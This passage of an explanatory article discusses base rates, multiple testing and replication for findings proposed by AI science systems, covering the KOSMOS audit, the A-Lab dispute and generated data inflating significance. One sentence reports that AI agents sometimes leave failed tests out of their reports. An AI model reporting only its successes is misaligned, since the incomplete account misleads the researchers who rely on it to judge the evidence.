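POPPER's tests used existing datasets, but its proof assumes that the model's training was independent of the data. A model trained on papers about a public dataset may choose tests that those papers already showed would succeed. New measurements, taken after the agent designs the experiment, avoid this problem, so the method may suit a laboratory better than a database. Even there, a 5% error rate means only that a false claim has a 5% chance of being confirmed. If most of the claims tested were implausible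 to begin with, a much larger share of the confirmed ones can be false.

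## Replication and how much a positive result shows

Even if a laboratory's test passes only 5% of false hypotheses, more than a third of its positive results can be wrong. Suppose the laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and the test detects 80% of the true ones and passes 5% of the false ones. These figures are hypothetical, chosen for easy arithmetic.

On average, the experiments detect 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and wrongly pass 4.5 of the 90 false ones. That makes 12.5 positive results, of which 8, or 64%, are true. The other 36% are false, even though each false hypothesis has only a 5% chance of passing, because nine times as many false hypotheses as true ones were tested.

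If a second laboratory independently repeats the positive experiments, with the same chances of error, it will on average confirm 6.4 of the 8 true hypotheses and 0.225 of the 4.5 false ones. About 97% of the twice-confirmed hypotheses are therefore true. The other 1.6 true hypotheses make up 27% of those that fail the repeat, so one failed repeat is not enough to rule a hypothesis out.

### When hypotheses are cheap

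The answer depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true before anyone tested them:

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Share of positives that are true | Share still true after an independent positive repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |

This matters for language models because they can produce hypotheses much faster than people can. Suppose a model adds 900 hypotheses to the original 100, and only 1% of the new ones are true. If the laboratory tests all 1,000, it should find about 15 true effects instead of 8. But it will also get about 49 false positives, so only 24% of its positive results will be true.

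If the model's suggestions were true more often than the scientists' own, adding them to the ideas being tested would make a positive result more believable. For most systems, nobody knows what share of the suggestions are true, partly because experts usually choose which ones to test.

Testing many hypotheses also makes it likely that at least one false hypothesis will pass. With 20 false hypotheses, the chance is 64%, as it was for the agent that tried 20 measures. (The match with the 64% above is a coincidence.) Someone who hears about only the positive result can't allow for the other 19 tests, which agents sometimes leave out of their reports.

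One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 hypotheses then has to pass at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive down to about 5%. But with the same sample size, the chance of detecting a true effect typically falls from 80% to about 41%. Another remedy is to keep the 5% threshold and independently repeat whatever passes. A true hypothesis then has a 64% chance of passing both tests. If all 20 hypotheses are false, the chance that any passes twice is also about 5%, and repeating the ones that pass requires only one extra experiment on average.

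An outside audit of KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature and analyses data, shows how hard it can be to correct a result afterwards for the search that produced it. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of the system's hypotheses about radiation against randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis was that the activity of the gene CDO1 before radiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on a certain group of genes afterwards. Across 16 cell lines the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated at least as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery.

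However, if the data covered 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would do as well as CDO1. If KOSMOS had chosen CDO1 by searching all 20,000 for a strong correlation, finding one this strong would not be surprising. The result would be much more impressive if KOSMOS had picked the gene from the literature before looking at the data.

The second hypothesis linked the activity of DNA-repair genes to a cell's response to radiation, and Nusrat and Nusrat judged it false. But the data covered only four cell lines. With so few, even a perfect match between the rankings by gene activity and by radiation response, in either direction, would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8.3% of the time. The data could not have given the hypothesis statistically significant support, so the lack of such support is weak evidence against it, and "unsupported" would be a fairer verdict than "false".

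The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. In data from 248 patients, these genes ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets of 12 genes. But on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk, 37% of random sets did at least as well, so the audit left the hypothesis unresolved.

### Repeats that share an error

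Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as KOSMOS. If the CDO1 correlation was a coincidence in those 16 cell lines, it would appear again however carefully they recalculated it. Their audit can catch mistakes in the analysis, but a replication would need other cell lines.

The 97% figure holds if the two experiments go wrong independently. Suppose that 1.5 of the 4.5 false positives came from a batch of mislabelled cells, and the second laboratory gets its cells from the same batch. Those 1.5 will pass again, along with an expected 0.15 from the other three. About 80% of the twice-confirmed hypotheses are then true, instead of 97%, and further repeats with the same cells won't expose the error.

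The spring experiment could fail in the same way. Someone who miscounts the bounces on every run will get a precise average that is still wrong. A second person might count correctly but borrow the same spring, whose label gives the wrong stiffness.

A useful replication changes whatever could plausibly have caused a false result. For a drug, this might mean buying the compound from another supplier, using cells from another source and having someone else write the analysis. If new people used the same software, they would repeat any error in it.

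### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted over 17 days. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*).

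Only part of this claim came from language models. Language-processing models trained on published recipes suggested the ingredients, but the targets came from databases of quantum-mechanical calculations. Other machine-learning models interpreted the X-ray data, and most of the dispute is about that interpretation and what counts as new.

X-rays scattered from a powder produce peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern for a proposed structure and adjusts the structure to fit the measured peaks. A good fit is evidence for the structure, but a different structure may fit equally well.

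Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They focused on 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of which needed human help. They found problems with 35, and some had more than one. In 18 cases the fit was very poor. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. Three compounds were already in a standard database.

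The most common problem, in 24 of the 36, concerned the order of the atoms. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random. The databases of calculations contained only ordered structures, because the calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in one place. Many of the A-Lab's targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. To show that it had made something new, the team needed evidence that the atoms were ordered.

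For Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted order of magnesium and nickel should have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern did not have one. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, almost exactly the width expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide (4.214 ångströms) to one part nickel oxide (4.172). An ordered crystal might have a similar width, so the missing peak is stronger evidence of a random mixture than the width is. Chemists have studied random mixtures of these two oxides for many years.

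For some other compounds, X-rays could hardly distinguish the ordered form from the disordered one. The two forms of one compound of lead, antimony and tin, for example, have almost identical X-ray patterns. Repeating the synthesis would give the same ambiguous result, so telling the forms apart requires another kind of measurement. Leeman and colleagues think the sample was probably the disordered form, which was already known.

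Leeman and colleagues made no new samples either. They reconstructed the X-ray data from plots in the published paper, and they acknowledge that the reconstructed data were lower in quality than the original. Their re-analysis was not a replication, but it was enough to question the novelty of the compounds because much of the problem was in the interpretation of the data.

The team's co-leader Gerbrand Ceder replied in December 2023, after critics first objected online. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the laboratory, but showing that a material is new requires the better refinement.

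The team's *Author Correction* (2026) says that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It drops one compound that had been in the training data. The team re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36, and found that X-ray data alone were inconclusive for the remaining four. Reviewers checked this re-analysis. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%, although a one-sentence summary on its PubMed Central page still gives the old figures of 41 and 58.

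Both sides use the number 36 but count different things. The critics' 36 are the compounds originally counted as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the sample. The correction's 36 are the compounds whose presence the team has since confirmed, with partly disordered versions counted as successes. In the correction, the team largely concedes the point about novelty but does not accept the critics' view that most of the products had been wrongly identified.

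A different laboratory that uses the same kind of prediction can repeat the same mistake. Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model for materials, proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and researchers then made it in a disordered form. According to Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, the compound was already known, and according to the article's subtitle, it was in MatterGen's training data.

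### Effects created by generated data

In the A-Lab dispute, the measurements were real and people disagreed about what they meant. Generative AI can also produce the measurements themselves. In the ScienceAlert article *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) warns that scientists may then see biological effects that never occurred. The article is based on *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026), an opinion piece with no experiment of its own.

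Burger distinguishes between using AI to generate hypotheses and using it to generate data. If a model hallucinates a promising drug, a laboratory may waste time on it, but the experiment should show that it doesn't work. If the model hallucinates the experimental data, the error is already in the evidence.

In *Dimensionality-modulated generative AI for safe biomedical dataset augmentation*, Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2025) started with an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in two groups. Only one of its three variables happened to differ significantly between the groups. They then used two generative methods, neither of them a language model, to add 1, 10, 50 or 100 points for every original one. The more points they added, the more significant the differences between the groups became, although they had collected no new information.

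The reason is that a statistical test treats every point as a separate observation. For two groups of n animals whose averages differ by d standard deviations, the usual test statistic is:

t = d√(n/2)

Suppose a drug does nothing, but ten treated mice happen to differ from ten untreated ones by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that a generator adds artificial mice with exactly the same average and spread as the real ones in each group:

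| Artificial mice per real mouse | Apparent mice per group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 510 | 0.000002 |

The data from the 20 real mice give no reason to think the drug works. With ten artificial mice added for each real one, the same chance difference passes the usual 5% significance threshold, and with 50 it looks overwhelming, even though the artificial mice add no evidence.

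Lötsch and colleagues propose a safeguard against generating too much data. Before generating any, they add a copy of each real variable, shuffled so that it has no true connection with the groups. Generation should stop if the shuffled copies start to look as important as the real variables. Across two artificial and six biomedical datasets, the ranking of variables remained stable with one generated point per original, but generating too many points disrupted it. They conclude that researchers could use up to 50% fewer laboratory animals.

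That conclusion seems too strong if researchers then run an ordinary significance test. A stable ranking shows that the most important variables stay near the top, but it doesn't show that the test still has a 5% false-positive rate. Under the assumptions in the mouse example, adding one artificial mouse per real one raises that rate to about 17%, and adding ten raises it above 50%. The test would have to account for the artificial mice not being independent observations.

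Data can match a real distribution without being faithful to the physics, as *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) points out. A language model could invent a table of spring experiments in which the loads and periods each have the right average and spread, but heavier loads bounce faster, the opposite of what happens on a real spring.

Burger does consider some uses of generated data in an analysis safer, such as producing extra control samples. In his view, exaggerated hallucinations would make the controls more varied, so researchers would be more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. This depends on the errors having no consistent direction, as he partly acknowledges. If a generator gave every control a slightly low value for one gene, the treated samples would look high for that gene even if the treatment did nothing.

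Generative AI can also alter real data during processing. For example, some models fill in missing values in maps of gene activity across a tissue. *From descriptive to generative* warns that the filled-in signals need independent validation before anyone treats them as discoveries. A replication should therefore measure the missing values, because the same model could produce the same false pattern in a new dataset.

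### Few independent replications so far

Independent replications of findings proposed by language models are still rare. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Most of these confirmations are first tests of a proposal, often run by people who worked with the system, rather than repeats by an unconnected laboratory.

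*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the researchers themselves called the leukaemia tests of Co-Scientist's proposals an initial validation step. The earlier liver study that Thakur describes is further evidence that Co-Scientist can propose useful candidates, but it tested different drugs for a different disease, so it doesn't replicate the finding that KIRA6 reduces the survival of leukaemia cells.

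For Robin's first successful drug, Y-27632, the earlier study supports the effect on eye cells but not Robin's new proposal to use such drugs to treat macular degeneration. Running a system in a new place isn't necessarily a replication. ChemAgents, a set of chemistry agents, completed a task in a second laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* counts this as evidence that the system could carry out the task, not as independent confirmation of its products.

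Two groups that reach the same conclusion may also have shared a source. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his group found the DNA repeats before Anthropic did and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Until someone settles this, it is safer not to count the two findings as independent.

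*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that even a successful repeat may confirm only the result, not the model's explanation. If another laboratory found that KIRA6 harms leukaemia cells, it would still need a separate experiment to show that the drug does so by blocking IRE1α.

Claims made by people also often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, using new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. The result was significant in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. The rate was 49% when each paper counted equally. For 24 claims, the result was significant in the opposite direction.

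The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers repeat only positive results. Suppose a treatment truly raises a score by 10 points, and each experiment has a standard error of 5. A result has to reach about 9.8 points to be significant, so about half of the experiments will find a significant effect, and the effects they find will average about 14 points. Repeating one of those experiments will usually give a smaller number, even though the effect is real.

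The replication rate also depends on the definition of success. Thirteen ways of judging the same project gave rates from 29% to 75%. None of these rates is the share of claims that are true. In the example at the start, 64% of the first positive results are true, but only 53% would pass a repeat, because the second experiment misses some true effects. The closeness of that 53% to the measured 55% is a coincidence and doesn't show that one in ten of the original hypotheses was true.

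The project covered economics, psychology and other social sciences, so its replication rate may not apply to a drug or a new material, although it cites similar results from preclinical cancer research. There are too few independent replications of findings proposed by language models to calculate a rate. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the models' positive results, including unpublicised ones, and other laboratories willing to repeat the work.
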